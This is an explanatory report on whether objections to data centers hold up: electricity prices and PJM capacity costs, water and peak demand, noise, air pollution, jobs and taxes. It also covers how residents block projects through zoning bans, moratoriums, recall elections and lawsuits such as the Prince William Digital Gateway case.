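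A large new customer can also lower bills, because many of a utility's network costs stay the same however much power it delivers. Suppose a utility spends $500 million a year on its network and sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh; one MWh is 1,000 kilowatt-hours). Customers then pay $50 per MWh for the network. If a data center buys another 1 million MWh at the same rate as everyone else and the network has room for it, the charge falls to about $45 per MWh. If the utility has to spend an extra $50 million a year on lines and substations, the charge stays at $50, and if it spends more than that, the other customers pay more than before.

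Even when the network has spare capacity, a higher wholesale price can cancel the benefit to other customers. In this example, they save about $45 million a year on network costs, but a $5/MWh increase in the wholesale price would cost them $50 million.

### The evidence up to 2024

The most optimistic study, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), estimates that data centers reduced residential electricity prices by about 6% from 2019 to 2024. Two of its three authors work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, which profit from selling more power.

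Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, so a simple comparison of states could make data centers' effect on electricity prices look more favorable than it is. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared states by the length of interstate highway planned in each in 1947. Fiber-optic cables, which data centers need, tend to follow those highways, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers. Modern electricity prices could not have influenced the 1947 plan. After controlling for population and economic output, the researchers found that electricity prices fell by about 0.4% for every 10% increase in data center capacity.

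Planned highways predict data center growth only weakly, with an F-statistic of 7.8, below the rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. A test that allows for this weakness still ruled out a price increase. A more serious problem is that states with a lot of highway are often large and spread out, which could make it easier to build power plants and keep prices down with or without data centers. The result held when Watten and colleagues controlled for new power generation, but that doesn't cover every such difference between states.

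Ryu and Hiatt of the University of Southern California found small price increases instead. Hiatt co-wrote a summary of their study for the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), a think tank that blames wind and solar power for rising rates. According to NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data center arrived, across 55 price zones in about 30 states. But doubling a utility's data center capacity was associated with only a 0.62% rise in residential prices, less than $1 a month for a typical household. They found no significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers. The retail results don't establish that data centers raised prices, because fast-growing areas could have both more data centers and higher prices for other reasons.

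The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared ZIP codes with data centers to others that had similar bills beforehand. Bills rose by about $0.90 a month more in the ZIP codes with data centers, but the difference was not statistically significant. This design can easily miss the effect people are worried about, because a utility usually charges the same rates throughout its territory. If a data center raises those rates, bills go up in both groups of ZIP codes.

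Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center, found that states where electricity use grew tended to have smaller price increases than average. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the energy consultancy E3, notes an exception in the region served by the grid operator PJM. The report also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in retail rates after a county's first data center arrived.

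These studies make it unlikely that data centers caused much of the national rise in household bills before 2025, but they are a poor guide to bills since then. Rivera Rivota and colleagues found that residential prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. PJM's customers also started paying far more for capacity in June 2025, after Watten's data end.

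### Paying for power plants to stand ready

PJM holds auctions to secure enough capacity for a future year that starts in June. It forecasts peak demand, power plants offer their capacity, and every winning plant receives the same price. A higher forecast can therefore raise payments to plants that have been running for decades.

Nearly all of the recent growth in that forecast comes from data centers. PJM (2025) raised its forecast of peak demand by about 5,250 MW between two successive auctions and attributed nearly 5,100 MW of that to them. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists the prices from each auction. Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centers:

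| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Total capacity cost | Part due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | – | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The four estimates add up to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. A price cap held down prices in the later auctions, so the falling percentages don't mean that data centers are becoming less of a problem. Monitoring Analytics (2026) calculated that the auction for 2026 would have cost $3.2 billion more under the uncapped rules that PJM had proposed.

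Customers are paying mostly for data centers that didn't exist when the auctions took place. In the auction for 2027, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was due to data centers that had not yet been built, according to Utility Dive. If some of those projects fail, whether because of local opposition or for other reasons, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

So far, high prices have attracted few new power plants, though they are supposed to attract enough to eventually bring prices back down. Power Magazine reported that only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity won a contract in the most recent auction.

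The monitor's $16.4 billion is best read as the change in the value of the auction, not the amount that customers will pay. According to the same article, some utilities own their plants or have separate contracts, so the auction price doesn't apply to all of their power.

In the first seven months of 2026, the capacity costs that the monitor attributed to data centers made up $10.48 of the $116.53 wholesale cost of each MWh, or 9% (Utility Dive, 2026). A home using 10 MWh a year would pay about $105 a year for these capacity costs, or $9 a month, if its supplier passed on the average cost.

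E3 attributes less of the increase to demand than the monitor does. It estimated that load growth caused about half of the jump in prices between the auctions for 2024 and 2025, and that plant retirements, new market rules and stricter ratings for fossil fuel plants caused the rest. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the monitor estimated what prices would have been without data centers, while E3 divided the increase among its causes. When supply is tight, a few thousand extra megawatts of demand raise prices more if supply has also fallen by a few thousand megawatts, so removing either change could eliminate most of the increase.

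### Energy and new lines

Energy, not capacity, accounted for most of PJM's wholesale price increase in 2025. The total wholesale cost rose from $55.52 to $82.67 per MWh, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Energy made up 61% of the increase, capacity 35% and transmission 3%.

Data centers probably caused a smaller share of the energy price increase than of the capacity increase. Fuel and related costs account for 58.5% of the rise in the energy price, and most of that came from gas. Average demand rose by only 3.7%. Still, the extra demand sometimes forced the operator to use more expensive plants, and the monitor's estimate of $10.48 excludes this effect.

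Transmission costs could become more important, because customers repay them over decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) found that $4.3 billion of projects approved in 2024 in seven PJM states served only to connect data centers to the grid. Many of these connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each, and utilities spread the cost across all their customers, according to the group's *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*. If customers repay about 12% of the cost each year, which is a rough assumption, the projects add about $500 million a year to a regional transmission bill of $15 billion, though data centers pay part of that increase.

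The people paying may live in a state that doesn't get the tax revenue. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents utility customers, filed a federal complaint claiming that Maryland homeowners will pay $1.6 billion over ten years for power lines that mainly serve data centers elsewhere (Energy Connects, *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says*, 2026). That is about $67 a year for each of the state's roughly 2.4 million households.

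Texas has no capacity market like PJM's, but a large build-out could raise bills there too. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled what would happen if developers built 371 announced Texas projects, totaling 38.9 GW, by 2030. In a representative case, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $164 a year for a home using 10,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges the other 32%. The increase fell to 0.92 cents if new gas plants were allowed near the data centers, and rose to 1.87 cents if data centers did not share transmission costs. These figures are not a forecast, because many announced projects will never open.

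### The 267% figure

In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that electricity in some places near data centers cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. It compared prices at tens of thousands of locations, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring* attributes the data to the analytics firm Grid Status.

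Wholesale electricity prices at individual points on the grid near data centers rose by as much as 267%. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in June 2026 that household bills near data centers had risen by that much. McCullough (2026), in *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, rated her claim mostly false and noted that CBS News and Fortune had made the same mistake.

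Supply, which includes wholesale power, makes up about 30% to 50% of an electricity bill. Even if all supply costs had risen by 267%, the bill would have risen by 80% to 134%. Utilities also average prices over many points on the grid, which dilutes an extreme increase at any one of them.

Part of the increase Bloomberg reported is also a recovery from unusually low prices, because it compared April 2025 with April 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand. PJM's average energy price for 2020 was $21.77 per MWh, the lowest for any year from 1998 to 2025. The 2025 average of $50.73 was 133% higher than in 2020, 86% higher than in 2019 and 33% higher than in 2018, but 37% lower than in 2022. Bloomberg's figure may still be accurate for the points and months it compared.

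A rise in electricity prices near data centers also doesn't show that the data centers caused it. Average residential prices rose 74% in Maryland from March 2021 to March 2026, but they rose 73% in Maine, which has very few large data centers. Storms and aging equipment were important causes of Maine's increase. Recovery from the 2024 winter storms alone costs the average Central Maine Power customer about $20 a month, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

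The industry's reply relies heavily on the EPRI study. The trade group NetChoice cites it to support technology companies' pledge that their data centers won't raise household bills. But Watten and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to large AI campuses or to a grid short of turbines and transformers. PJM is already much more like that kind of grid. E3 makes a better argument for the industry, which is that its earlier study for Virginia's legislature found no sign that households had subsidized data centers. The legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), nevertheless projected in December 2024 that rising demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

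The objection that data centers raise electricity bills has been well founded in the PJM region since June 2025, where they add roughly $9 a month to a typical household's bill through capacity charges alone. Data centers are a weak explanation for price increases across the country before then. Neighbors' bills may even fall where the grid has spare capacity and the data center pays for its own connection.

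### Water on site and at the power plant

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, and the power plants that supply their electricity use water too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023 and another 211 billion through their electricity supply. The larger figure matters for national water use, but the power plants may be far from the data center and draw on different rivers, so a town deciding on a rezoning has more reason to worry about the water a data center would take from the town's own supply.

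*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects data centers' water use from company reports, utility data and government records. If data centers keep using as much water per unit of computing energy as in 2024, they will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons a year by 2030, or 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw. But data centers evaporate about three-quarters of what they take, while other customers return most of theirs through the sewers. Data centers would therefore account for 4% to 7% of the water that public systems lose to evaporation and other uses.

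Annual totals can also understate the strain on water systems on hot days. A system needs treatment plants, pumps and pipes big enough for the day of highest demand, and data centers need the most cooling in hot weather, when residents are also watering their lawns. Han and colleagues found that a data center's peak daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. A typical public system's peak is 1.5 to 2.5 times its average.

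In one extreme case, Microsoft expected a Wisconsin site to use an average of 23,000 gallons of water a day but asked for up to 700,000, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). At about 300 gallons a day per household, the average is what 77 homes use and the peak is what more than 2,300 use. A company could truthfully tell residents that a data center uses little water over a year, even though the utility has to plan for a small town's worth of new demand.

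Han and colleagues estimate that data centers across the country will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day. Efficiency gains of 10% a year would reduce the range to 227 to 604 million. These estimates depend on the ratio of peak to average use, which companies rarely disclose, so the researchers inferred it from limited public records.

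Some water systems don't have enough spare capacity for even one large data center. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center company asked for 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's whole surplus. A representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water." Money can solve part of this problem, and one technology company has committed up to $400 million for water infrastructure in Louisiana. But finding a new source and bringing it into service can take 20 years.

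### Google and The Dalles

The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people in a dry part of Oregon, has hosted Google data centers since 2006. Google used 12% of the city's water in 2012 and a third in 2024, according to OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026) reported that Google used nearly 550 million gallons in 2025, or almost 40% of the city's water. The rest of the city therefore used around 830 million gallons.

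Google's use averaged 1.5 million gallons of water a day. If it used twice that on the hottest day, the city had to supply it with 3 million gallons that day. Han and colleagues often found much higher ratios of peak to average use.

In return, Google completed $28 million of water projects for the city under a 2021 agreement, including a system that stores treated water underground for later use, Columbia Gorge News reported. Google says the storage system and the groundwater rights it donated give the city more than 100 million extra gallons a year. But Google's water use rose by 26% in 2025, or about 113 million gallons, which was enough to use up that extra supply.

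The city also wants to expand a reservoir in the Mount Hood National Forest. Mayor Richard Mays told OPB that Google was "really not a factor in this at all" and that the city had planned the expansion anyway. City officials later criticized OPB's reporting. Ehrlich (2026) defended it in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* and pointed to a 2021 agreement that would guarantee Google water for two new buildings. The city may well have wanted a larger reservoir without Google, but a customer that uses 40% of the water must affect how soon the city needs one and how large it has to be.

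By contrast, data centers in Hillsboro, in a wetter part of the same state, used about 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76% of the city's water (City of Hillsboro, 2026). The city can treat 41.7 million gallons a day and needs about 30 million on its busiest day, according to its *Data Centers Fact Sheet*. Its data centers could use several times as much water without exhausting the spare capacity.

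### Closed loops

Developers often answer concerns about water by promising closed-loop cooling, in which the same liquid circulates past the computers repeatedly. The loop itself needs little new water, but the heat still has to leave the building. Some sites use dry coolers, which blow air over pipes, and others use cooling towers, which evaporate water. A promise of closed-loop cooling therefore doesn't establish how much water a site will use. To judge that, residents would also need to know how the site will get rid of heat on the hottest day.

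Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity, especially in hot weather. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that evaporative cooling reduces peak summer electricity demand at one company's Louisiana campuses by 25% to 35%. At those rates, a campus that needs 300 MW with evaporative cooling would need 400 to 460 MW without it. The extra demand would come when PJM and other grid operators are most worried about shortages, and generating the extra power may use water elsewhere.

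The water objection is strongest against a large data center that uses evaporative cooling and draws on a small or dry water system already close to its limit in summer. It is weak against a dry-cooled data center, or one in a city with as much spare water capacity as Hillsboro. Comparing peak daily demand with what the utility can supply that day is a much better test of the objection than gallons per year or a percentage of national water use.

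### Noise

Most of the constant noise from a data center comes from fans and chillers, which run day and night. Backup diesel generators are louder but usually run only for tests and power failures. Some new AI data centers also have gas turbines on site, which can run all the time.

An increase of 10 decibels (dB) sounds about twice as loud. In open air, the sound from a small source drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. At that rate, a data center that produces 60 dB at 100 meters, roughly the level of a conversation, would produce about 54 dB at 200 meters and 42 dB at 800 meters. The World Health Organization's guideline for average nighttime noise outside homes in Europe is 40 dB. Near a building with hundreds of fans, the level may fall more slowly because the sound comes from a wide area. Walls and hills can block some of the sound.

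JLARC found that data center noise in Virginia was generally too quiet to damage hearing and often complied with local noise ordinances. The industry can fairly cite this finding, but it doesn't refute residents' complaints that a hum keeps them awake. Ordinances often use a measure that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, which travels well and passes easily through walls. Many also target temporary noise, such as that from parties and construction sites, rather than continuous noise.

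Noise is a reasonable objection when a developer wants to put large cooling equipment within a few hundred meters of homes. The objection is much weaker at greater distances, and a county can require a sound study and quieter equipment before construction. If a developer agrees to use dry cooling to save water, the noise can get worse because dry cooling needs more fans.

### Air pollution

Diesel generators emit fine soot and nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A large campus may have more than a hundred generators, but each usually runs for only a small part of the year. JLARC found that data centers' generators produced less than 4% of nitrogen oxide emissions in Northern Virginia, the densest data center market in the world, and 0.1% or less of the region's particulate pollution. Exposure next to a site can still be higher than the regional average during testing or a long power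 failure.

Gas turbines that power a data center all year are a much bigger concern. In July 2025, the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, gave the AI company xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with a total capacity of up to 247 MW, at its Memphis data center. Each year, the permit allows the site to emit 87 tons of nitrogen oxides and nearly 10 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

xAI had been running turbines there before it had this permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents, counted 35 turbines from the air that spring, with a combined capacity of about 421 MW. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the turbines ran constantly in both cases, that is roughly 8 to 13 times as much pollution per unit of electricity as the permit allows. The law center's figure is an estimate from the project's opponents,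 and neither number measures the air that residents breathed. But the gap is plausible, because catalytic controls like those the permit relies on can remove most of a turbine's nitrogen oxides.

Local air pollution is usually a modest problem when a data center runs on grid power and uses diesel only for backup. The objection to air pollution is much stronger when a developer proposes to run turbines near homes, particularly before regulators have set emissions limits or the company has installed pollution controls.

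### Jobs

Data centers provide many jobs during construction but few afterward. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building in Virginia employed up to about 1,500 construction workers at the busiest point and then about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. At the $1,750 per square foot that Relae uses to estimate missing prices, such a building would cost about $440 million, or almost $9 million per permanent job.

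Developers say that counting only permanent jobs at a data center leaves out suppliers and continuing construction. That argument has some merit in Virginia, where companies have built data centers one after another for years and a worker who finishes one can move to the next. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state, mostly through construction and its effects on other businesses. A rural county with a single campus can't expect the same result, because construction may last only a year or two and many of the electricians may come from elsewhere.

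### Tax revenue

Local taxes are a much better argument for data centers than permanent jobs. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, taxes on data centers provided about 31% of local government revenue, according to JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. The county taxes the computers as well as the buildings. Data centers also add few schoolchildren and little traffic, so they cost the county much less in services than housing of similar value. Loudoun has used the money to cut the tax rate on homes.

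Other places may not do as well as Loudoun, which benefits from having so many data centers. Its revenue also depends on companies replacing their computers regularly, because the machines' taxable value falls quickly. A local government can also give away much of the benefit to attract a project. The Dalles awarded Google tax breaks worth up to $260 million, according to ITPro's *Google data centre soaks up a third of Oregon city's water supply*.

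State governments often lose revenue even when counties gain it, because many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal year 2023. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, calculated that over ten years the state got back 48 cents for each dollar it gave up. In less than two years, Texas raised its estimate of its exemption's cost in fiscal year 2025 from $130 million to about $1 billion, because companies were buying far more equipment than officials had expected.

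The value of a sales tax exemption to a state depends on how many data centers would have come without it. Suppose a state waives $100 million of sales tax and collects $48 million in other taxes from the same projects. If none would have come otherwise, the state is $48 million better off. If all would have come anyway, it is $100 million worse off. The state breaks even if the exemption attracted about two-thirds of the investment. That share is hard to estimate because every company has a reason to claim it would have gone elsewhere.

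Residents are right to be skeptical when a developer promises lasting jobs. The objection that a data center will bring a county little money is often wrong where the county taxes the equipment and hasn't waived most of the tax in advance. The objection to state tax exemptions is stronger, especially in states where developers already have good reasons to build.

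## How do residents stop or delay a project?

Who hears the objections to a project often matters more than whether they are well founded. A county board can refuse a rezoning because its members believe the neighbors about noise, while a court reviewing the board's decision will mostly consider whether the board followed the law. Residents may therefore stop a data center with an argument unrelated to water or electricity bills.

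Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's latest count, which covers the third quarter of 2026. According to McLaren, officials formally denied 7 and ended 4 with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other 5. Official decisions were less common in Data Center Watch's first report, in which developers had withdrawn 4 of the 6 blocked projects and none had been formally denied.

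Officials may have become more willing to deny projects, but these lists are short. Even if denials were equally common in both lists, there would be about a 7% chance of finding none among Data Center Watch's six projects. Relae also counts only projects whose end it can confirm from public documents, which favors denials because votes are recorded in minutes, while a quiet withdrawal may leave no public document.

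The breakdown shows how each project ended, but not necessarily why, since developers often withdraw to avoid losing a vote. Elections and lawsuits are not separate categories, but they can lead to any of the three outcomes.

### Losing a vote, or leaving before one

Project Jarvis, a $13.5 billion campus in Florida, was cancelled without ever receiving a binding refusal. It was the largest cancellation in Heatmap Pro's count for early 2026. The developer wanted to put up to 15 million square feet of buildings on about 1,200 acres of former citrus groves outside Fort Pierce. The land was designated agricultural, so the developer needed St. Lucie County to approve a change of use. County staff recommended approval, according to Hoodline's *Mega Data Farm Outside Fort Pierce Slams Brakes As AI Crackdown Looms* (2026).

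Residents argued against the project before St. Lucie County's Planning and Zoning Board on October 16, 2025. Several called it sprawl, WQCS's *St. Lucie County planning board votes against billion-dollar data center proposal* (2025) reported. Board members complained that the application lacked a tenant, an economic impact report and a traffic study that covered construction. The board voted 4–2 against the project, according to Stet News' *Massive data storage facility on fast track* (2025).

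Officials have wide discretion over such changes, and the gaps in the application gave the board a safe reason to vote no. But its vote was only a recommendation, and the county commissioners still had to hold two more hearings.

The developer withdrew in February 2026, four months after the hearing, so the commissioners never voted. Commissioner Cathy Townsend said the project wasn't dead and the developer was waiting to see what state lawmakers would do, Hoodline reported. Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed giving local governments more power to block large AI data centers, according to WPTV's *Developer of St. Lucie County data center project may withdraw plan*. Residents had already made approval doubtful, and DeSantis's proposal made it more so. It is unclear which mattered more to the developer.

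In Pinal County, Arizona, the advisory Planning and Zoning Commission recommended a rezoning for the La Osa project, but the elected Board of Supervisors, which held the binding vote, rejected it 4–1 on August 26, 2026. The law firm Holland & Hart attributes the denial to unresolved concerns about water, power and the surrounding land, and to the county's lack of zoning standards for data centers.

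Even a binding denial blocks only what the developer asked for. In July 2026, commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, rejected a plan to make Project Tango a 600 MW campus of 3.5 million square feet. But a 2016 county approval still allows warehouses and a 206,000-square-foot data center on the site, according to WLRN (2026). That data center would be about 6% of the size of the proposed campus. WPTV reported that the commissioners also denied the application "without prejudice", so the developer can reapply without waiting a year.

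### Taking data centers out of the zoning code

Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, persuaded the city to change its zoning rules for all sites. Diode Ventures had proposed a $1.5 billion data center called the Harper Road Technology Park. In June 2024, the group Don't Dump Data in Peculiar and other residents objected to its appearance, noise and effect on property values. The Board of Aldermen, the city's elected council, sent the proposal back to the planners in August. On October 3, the planning commission announced an ordinance that would remove data centers from the zoning code two weeks later, according to Data Center Watch.

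A zoning code typically lists the uses it allows in each district and prohibits the rest. If a city takes data centers off the list, a developer can no longer get permission to build one unless the developer already has vested rights. Developers gain these legal protections once they have an approval and, in many states, have spent money relying on it. The city doesn't have to find anything wrong with a particular project, and courts usually defer to such general policy decisions.

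A city's ban applies only within its borders, and a later council can repeal it. In some states, a total ban is also open to legal challenge. Pennsylvania courts, for example, can strike down an ordinance that excludes a legitimate land use from an entire municipality, so a borough there is safer limiting data centers to a few districts. Developers have started suing local authorities over bans and restrictions, according to TechRadar.

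Two years later, Diode dropped another site in Henderson County, Texas, where residents couldn't ask for a zoning ban because Texas counties have no general power to zone. Opponents formed a volunteer coalition, Save Cedar Creek Lake, in early 2026, and thousands of people signed a petition. Diode ended its work there by July, while the project was still in preliminary planning. The company told the Texas Tribune (2026) that it had consulted the community and officials, and that it only pursues sites with suitable infrastructure and long-term viability. The petition may therefore have been one of several reasons.

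### Pausing applications

A moratorium gives a local government time to write new rules before it has to decide on more projects. Citrus County, Florida, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers in May 2026. County leaders wanted to address concerns about water, power and noise first, according to Tampa Bay 28.

The Deltona Corporation was seeking heavy industrial zoning, which could have allowed data centers, for a 798-acre expansion of the Holder Industrial Park in Citrus County, Florida. It needed both a rezoning and an amendment to the comprehensive plan, the county's long-range plan for land use (352Today, 2026). *Developer withdraws Proposed Data Center Project in Citrus County, Florida* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the commissioners refused Deltona's request to postpone a vote scheduled for July 14. The company withdrew both applications on June 23.

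The commissioners still planned to vote on these applications despite the moratorium. But the moratorium made approval less valuable, because even with industrial zoning, Deltona probably couldn't have offered the land for a data center until at least May 2027. Nobody had announced a data center for the site, so it would be reasonable to leave this case out of a count of cancelled projects.

A moratorium usually lets a local government refuse to accept or decide applications while it studies the issue. State law determines how the government must adopt the moratorium and how long it can last. The government generally can't use a moratorium to cancel vested rights, and a court may object if officials keep extending it without working on new rules.

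Landowners sometimes argue that a moratorium takes their property and that the government owes them compensation. In 2002, the US Supreme Court held that a temporary ban on development doesn't automatically require compensation, in a case about moratoriums around Lake Tahoe that had lasted 32 months in total. It also suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of moratoriums longer than a year, which gives local governments a reason to choose six or twelve months.

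The law firm McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local governments that had adopted bans or restrictions by August 2026 (*State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026). That number includes weaker measures as well as permanent bans. A county that replaces its moratorium with noise limits and larger required setbacks has delayed projects and made them more expensive, but still allows them.

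### Replacing the officials

Residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, stopped a data center by voting out officials who supported it. Roundhouse Digital Infrastructure had proposed the $100 million project with the support of the local port authority. Opponents worried about higher utility rates and doubted the developer's credibility. They forced a recall election, which lets voters remove officials before their terms end. Voters removed two port officials in June 2023, and the new board cancelled the project in July.

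Virginia doesn't hold recall elections for town councils, so opponents of Amazon's project in Warrenton had to wait for the regular election in November 2024. They then voted out every council member who had supported it, and everyone on the new council opposed it. Town staff had already approved the site plan, and a council generally can't revoke a valid approval just because its members have changed, although Data Center Watch wrote that the new council had a mandate to block the project. The formal obstacle to the project in March 2025 was a court order that halted it for at least a year.

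The new board in King George County, Virginia, had a similar problem when it reopened the county's deal with Amazon. In April 2024, it voted to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land, which could have returned it to agricultural zoning, but the dispute was still unresolved almost a year later. Elections therefore help opponents most before the final approval, or if a court later cancels that approval and the new officials must decide whether to grant it again.

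### Ending a tax break

State lawmakers can make a project less attractive without banning it. If a state with a 6% sales tax ends its exemption for data center equipment, $1 billion of computers will cost a company another $60 million. The company will pay the tax again whenever it replaces them. Residents can lobby the legislature to end the exemption, but the change would affect data centers across the state.

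There is little evidence that tax changes have stopped particular projects. The suspended projects in Minnesota and South Dakota are a weak example. In the statement Egan quotes, Data Center Watch doesn't name them or explain how much the tax changes mattered, and several of the companies in Minnesota blamed slow permitting.

Virginia is a slightly better example. In 2026, leading Democrats in the state Senate tried to end or phase out an exemption that costs the state nearly $2 billion a year, according to Potomac Local (2026). Bloomberg reported that this dispute influenced Compass Datacenters' decision to abandon its part of the Prince William Digital Gateway, but Compass had also just lost a major court case over the project.

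### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway would have been the largest data center campus in the world, with up to 37 buildings next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site in northern Virginia. Its developers were Compass, backed by Brookfield Asset Management, and QTS, owned by Blackstone.

Data Center Watch valued the Digital Gateway plan at $24.7 billion. The developers estimated $100 billion of spending and a capacity of up to 5 GW, according to w.media's *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina* (2026). At the $10 million to $13.5 million per megawatt implied by other projects, 5 GW would cost $50 billion to $68 billion. The $100 billion estimate may include the computers, and the $24.7 billion estimate may cover only part of the campus.

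In July 2021, the Prince William Board of County Supervisors started amending its comprehensive plan to allow the campus, and it adopted the amendment in November 2022. Residents sued over the amendment, arguing that supervisors had a legal duty to listen to and consider the comments at a public hearing. The courts disagreed and the residents lost, according to *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley* (Raphael, 2026), the appeals court opinion on the later rezonings.

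The developers then applied for three rezonings that would allow about 22 million square feet of buildings on 1,760 acres. The planning commission recommended that the board deny all three. County staff agreed, partly because the developers hadn't shown exactly where the buildings would go.

The board scheduled its hearing for December 12, 2023. The day before, a lawyer for nearby landowners warned that the county had not advertised the hearing properly and threatened to sue. Supervisor Robert Weir proposed postponing it until the county had given proper notice, but the board voted five to three against him. It then heard about six hours of presentations and more than 17 hours of public comment.

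The meeting lasted 27 hours. A motion to deny the rezonings failed on a 4–4 tie, and a motion to approve them passed 4–3, with one abstention. Chair Ann Wheeler, whose term was about to end, cast the deciding vote.

### The newspaper notices

State law required the county to advertise the hearing in a newspaper at least twice, with at least six days between the first two notices. The county's ordinance also required at least five days between the second notice and the hearing. The county planned to meet both requirements with notices in The Washington Post on November 28 and December 5.

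The board's clerk sent the newspaper the notice on November 20. The Post replied that she had to confirm the order by the following afternoon, and she missed the deadline. The first notice therefore didn't run. The county kept the hearing date and published notices on December 2, 5 and 9 instead. No two of them met both timing rules:

| Notices | Days between them (minimum 6) | Days from the later notice to the hearing (minimum 5) | Both rules met? |
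|---|---|---|---|
| November 28 and December 5 (planned) | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| December 2 and 5 | 3 | 7 | No |
| December 5 and 9 | 4 | 3 | No |
| December 2 and 9 | 7 | 3 | No |

The county had also failed to make the proposed ordinances available in time. Its notices directed readers to the clerk's office, but the clerk didn't receive the documents until December 7. When one witness, Kara Klaas, took the first notice to the office on December 4 and asked to see the ordinances, staff told her they would not be available for another three days.

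Two groups of landowners challenged the notices within the 30 days allowed after the vote, and their cases initially had opposite results. Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed one suit in October 2024. The judge agreed that the county had broken the timing rules, but excused the violation under a state law that protects local governments when a newspaper fails to publish a correct and timely notice.

The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners had brought the other suit. Judge Kimberly Irving held a five-day trial in June 2025, partly to determine whether the clerk or the newspaper was at fault. She found the clerk at fault, so the exception did not apply. In August, she ruled all three rezonings void.

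On March 31, 2026, the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld her decision and found that Hudson had wrongly dismissed the same claim. The rezonings were "void ab initio", meaning they had never legally taken effect. The county and the developers had argued that opponents who knew about the hearing, or even spoke at it, couldn't complain about the notices. The court rejected this because public notices protect the whole community's chance to take part, as Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) explains.

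### Who was allowed to sue

The landowners also had to prove standing, the right to bring the case. For each rezoning, at least one plaintiff had to live nearby and face a harm different from the general public's. Cameron Rohrer lived 130 feet from one site and worried about noise and his well. Jeffrey Jensen kept 25 beehives, and Jose Medina owned two noise-sensitive polo horses. For the southern rezoning, the court relied on a single plaintiff, Stephanie Chartrand, whose property was 986 feet away.

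The developers replied that they had promised to limit noise at residential land to 60 dB during the day and 55 dB at night. Raphael pointed out that the developers' own presentation had put the noise level of woodland at about 15 dB, and that the limits did not cover construction. This evidence helped establish that the neighbors had enough at stake to sue. The court did not have to decide whether the data centers would be unacceptably noisy.

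### Why the county didn't vote again

The ruling did not prohibit data centers on the site, so the county could have published new notices, held another hearing and approved the rezonings again. But voters had since elected supervisors with concerns about the process and the project, according to the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group that had also challenged the rezonings. The original vote was 4–3, so one switched vote could have reversed it.

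The county had spent more than $1.7 million defending the project, according to Juriga and Ray (2026), in *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition*. It left the case in April 2026, and Compass also decided not to contest the ruling, according to WTOP's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026). QTS continued alone to the Virginia Supreme Court but withdrew its appeal on July 2, ending the project. QTS said only that it had decided "after careful consideration", according to the notice quoted in InsideNoVa's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*.

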